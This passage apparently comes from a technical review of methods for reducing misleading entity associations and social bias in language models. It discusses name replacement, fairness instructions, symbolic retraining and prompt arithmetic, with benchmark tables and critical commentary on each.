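Later methods address this problem. AdaCAD adapts decoding to conflicts between the documents and the model's own knowledge. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) is designed to keep the correction from making answers worse. Any such method still has to judge, for each question, whether to rely on the documents or the model's memory.

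### Replacing names

Another option is to replace the name that triggers the memory. Gui and Ji cite a 2023 causal analysis of this "entity bias" by Fei Wang and colleagues. A neutral placeholder hides everything the model has learned about the name. A similar name, such as that of another actress, keeps the type of entity the same but may bring its own associations.

Gui and Ji tested OpenAI models on PrOntoQA, a benchmark in which a model reads a list of facts and judges whether a statement follows from them. One version used familiar facts, such as "every tabby is a cat". Another swapped the terms so that the facts contradicted common sense, and a third used nonsense words such as "xvua". The nonsense version gives a rough estimate of how well replacing words could work if the method always found the right words to hide.

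| Model | Familiar | Misleading | Nonsense | Break-even share of misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83.50% | 61.25% | 78.00% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini, with written reasoning | 87.00% | 74.00% | 80.05% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 85.00% | 67.00% | 78.25% | 38% |
| GPT-4o, with written reasoning | 86.50% | 80.25% | 80.50% | 96% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For GPT-4o mini without reasoning, replacing the names would lower the score by 5.5 points on familiar questions and raise it by 16.75 on misleading ones, so it would raise the overall score if more than a quarter of the questions were misleading. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, it did almost as well on misleading names as on nonsense ones, so replacing them would barely help.

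On CLadder, the benchmark of causal questions that Yu and Zhou also used, the three versions gave similar scores. Replacing familiar names helps little when those names do not mislead the model.

Replacing names with placeholders can also hide information the model needs, as when Yu and Zhou's placeholders concealed which drink was poison. In the *Hairspray* question, hiding the nine listed names would rule out "Jaret", but hiding Kerry Marie Butler's name as well would remove the answer.

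### Steering a model by instruction

In *Prompting Fairness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to control how social information reaches a model's decision. Their graph shows two routes, one through the facts of the situation and one through text that mentions the social category. They propose three kinds of instruction, which tell the model to rely on the facts, to assume that men and women are equally common in each job, or to ignore gender.

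In one example, a driver offers a teacher a ride, "but she had an accident on the way". To work out who "she" is, the combined method first prompts the model with a question that omits the pronoun, asking whether the driver or the teacher is more likely to have had the accident. It then puts the model's answer before the original question and adds that men and women are equally likely to hold either job.

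The decision is provably independent of the social category if the instructions make the category independent of several internal representations, including the two that feed directly into the decision. Nobody can check from a model's outputs alone whether the instructions do this.

The proof also has a gap, because it treats the representations separately. Suppose the category A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, one representation is an independent coin flip F, and the other is T, which is 1 when F and A differ and 0 otherwise. Neither F nor T alone carries any information about A, but together they determine it. The theorem therefore needs the stronger condition that A is independent of the two representations taken together.

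They tested the method on WinoBias, a set of sentences whose pronouns match or contradict stereotypes about jobs. The table shows accuracy on the sentences that require knowledge of the world.

| Model | Contradicts stereotype | Matches stereotype | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.0% → 73.3% | 79.2% → 74.0% | 36.2 → 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0% → 72.7% | 94.0% → 84.7% | 31.1 → 11.9 |
| Claude 2 | 67.6% → 74.1% | 92.1% → 75.2% | 24.6 → 1.1 |
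| GPT-4 | 82.5% → 94.6% | 98.0% → 96.7% | 15.5 → 2.2 |

GPT-4 improved overall, but Claude 2's gap closed mainly because it got worse on the stereotypical sentences, and its average accuracy fell from 79.9% to 74.6%. A model that had relied on the stereotype to get those sentences right would be expected to lose some accuracy. That would not explain why Claude 2 also lost 11 to 12 points on both kinds of sentence in an easier set, where grammar alone determines the answer.

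A separate comparison covered each part of the method alone and both together, using sentences that contradict stereotypes. GPT-4 scored 70.8% with the plain question, 71.6% with the added assumption about jobs, 92.0% with only its answer to the neutral question added, and 94.6% with both. Most of the gain therefore came from adding the neutral answer, a form of replacement, and very little came from the assumption. The assumption helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its score from 64.2% with the neutral answer alone to 72.7% with both.

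The same approach helped on BBQ questions where the text does give the answer. For these, the neutral question called the two people Person X and Person Y. GPT-4's accuracy on questions about socio-economic status rose from 68.4% to 97.6%, compared with 87.2% when the prompt contained eight worked examples. Because "unknown" was one of the options, the original errors could have come from stereotypes or from excessive caution, and accuracy alone does not show which.

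Removing every influence of a social category may go further than a user wants. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, let the user choose which effects to remove. In their example, an analyst wants invented stories about job applicants in which sex has no direct effect on employment or salary, but differences that arise through education remain. Their system estimates the effects from population data, removes the ones the analyst selected, draws each applicant's attributes from the adjusted population and has a language model write the story.

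Suppose men in the data earn $10,000 more than women on average, and that $3,000 of this gap is a direct effect of sex, $2,000 comes from differences in employment unrelated to education, $4,000 from education and $1,000 from age. Removing the first two amounts leaves a gap of $5,000. The causal graph here describes people, so it avoids the difficulty of drawing an arrow from a model's bias to the prompt. The result still depends on suitable data and the right graph, and a language model helps to draw that graph.

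### Retraining with letters in place of events

Gui and Ji also built replacement into training. Their graph, discussed earlier, treats the events in a problem as irrelevant to its logic. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini finds the events in each training question and replaces them with symbols, so that "husbands set the alarm" becomes a statement that a certain variable equals 1.
2. A program assigns a random capital letter to each symbol.
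3. The researchers train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on the converted questions with their reasoning and answers.
4. Test questions go through the same conversion before the trained model sees them.

Assigning letters at random prevents the model from learning a new link between a letter and a type of problem. When the researchers assigned them in alphabetical order instead, accuracy rose faster at first but levelled off significantly lower.

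All the training questions used familiar events. The table compares ordinary training with training on letters. Each cell gives accuracy on familiar, misleading and nonsense questions, in that order.

| Training data | Method | PrOntoQA | CLadder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions | Ordinary | 99.5%, 70.8%, 79.0% | 68.0%, 68.9%, 62.7% |
| 100 questions | Letters | 87.5%, 82.5%, 81.0% | 76.0%, 78.0%, 69.4% |
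| 200 questions | Ordinary | 100%, 75.0%, 80.3% | 68.7%, 68.9%, 66.1% |
| 200 questions | Letters | 95.0%, 88.5%, 92.0% | 79.0%, 79.9%, 73.7% |
| 90% of the data | Ordinary | 100%, 74.0%, 83.8% | 95.4%, 95.7%, 88.1% |
| 90% of the data | Letters | 99.5%, 93.0%, 96.8% | 93.1%, 94.6%, 88.6% |

PrOntoQA provides good evidence for the method. Additional ordinary training barely improved accuracy on misleading questions, while training on letters raised it to 93%. On CLadder, letters helped when training data were scarce, but the advantage nearly disappeared with the larger training set. The ordinary model did as well on misleading CLadder questions as on familiar ones, so a shortcut based on familiar events cannot explain why letters helped there. Converting the questions to letters may instead have made them easier to learn from.

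Gui and Ji's claim that the loss on familiar questions stayed within 3% holds for the largest training set, but with 100 training questions the loss on PrOntoQA was 12 points. They also emphasise that the small model beat GPT-4o on misleading questions after training on 100 examples. However, the small model received questions that GPT-4o mini had already turned into symbols, which is part of the work of answering them, while GPT-4o had to answer the original wording.

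### Subtracting a learned prompt

*When Prompts Interact* (Sheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) deals with a recorded confounder. In its datasets, a variable Z, such as the hospital where a doctor wrote a clinical note, is related to both the text and its correct label. In one training set, 83% of the texts with Z = 1 had a positive label, compared with 17% of those with Z = 0. The hardest test reversed these proportions, so a classifier that had learned to infer the label from Z would do badly.

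Their method uses soft prompts, which are trainable numbers placed before the text while the model's own weights stay fixed. It trains one soft prompt to predict the label, then estimates the change to that prompt that would best predict Z. In this second stage it treats the model's response to small changes as linear. The final prompt is

P = P_task + λ × (change that predicts Z),

where a negative λ subtracts the change. The researchers choose λ on validation data by looking at the group for which the classifier does worst. The procedure resembles suppressing a direction in a network's activations, but it acts on the input.

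They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to compare it with a simpler version that trains both prompts from the same starting point. The scores below come from the reversed test, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. In the "less often" column, positive labels were rarer in the training texts with Z = 1, and in the last column they were more common.

| Task | Z | Less often: simple → new | More often: simple → new |
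|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Mention of Black identity | 0.534 → 0.788 | 0.706 → 0.751 |
| Hate speech | Source of the text | 0.453 → 0.656 | 0.497 → 0.532 |
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | Hospital | 0.864 → 0.919 | 0.581 → 0.654 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | Clothing or other product | 0.951 → 0.967 | 0.957 → 0.978 |
| Discharge or death | Patient's sex | 0.413 → 0.443 | 0.451 → 0.509 |

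The new version scored higher every time, but some of the differences are well within the variation between runs. For hate speech in the last column, the new version's standard deviation over five runs was 0.178. The main results also leave out the task prompt on its own, so they show that one way of subtracting is better than another but don't measure how much subtraction helps.

Scores stayed near chance on the discharge-or-death dataset. Estimating the confounder's change from the original starting point also worked better there than estimating it from the trained task prompt. Sheng and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a possible strong entanglement between the features that predict the label and those that predict the confounder. A change estimated from the original starting point would then contain less information about the label, so subtracting it would harm the task less but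 also remove less of the confounding.

The benefit may not extend to larger models. The new version raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score on the hate speech and drug abuse tasks from 0.807 to 0.845, but Qwen3-8B's average stayed at about 0.91.

### Requirements and costs

| Correction | What someone must know | Access needed | Loss on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | How often each answer should be right | Answer probabilities | Up to 2.4 points |
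| Context-aware decoding | When to trust the documents over memory | Token probabilities | Can spoil answers the model already knew |
| Replacing names | Which names to hide, and that the task does not need them | Prompts only | 5.5 to 7 points for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on PrOntoQA |
| Neutral question with instructions | The social category, and a version of the question without it | Prompts only | Up to 17 points on stereotypical sentences |
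| Training on letters | Which phrases are events, and that the logic does not depend on them | Model weights, plus a second model to convert questions | 0.5 to 12 points on PrOntoQA |
| Prompt arithmetic | The value of Z for every training text | Model weights | About 0.01 on the drug abuse task, relative to the simpler version |

Only prompt arithmetic requires a measured confounder. The other methods rely on a judgement about which part of the input or output is irrelevant, and they can be useful whether or not a confounder causes the unwanted link. But none of these methods can correct for an influence that nobody has identified, and the ability to do so was the appeal of the front-door formula.

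Whether the losses matter depends on how often familiar associations mislead the model in practice. On PrOntoQA, training on letters with 100 examples would raise overall accuracy only if more than about half the questions were misleading. That threshold falls to 27% with 200 examples and to about 3% with 90% of the data.
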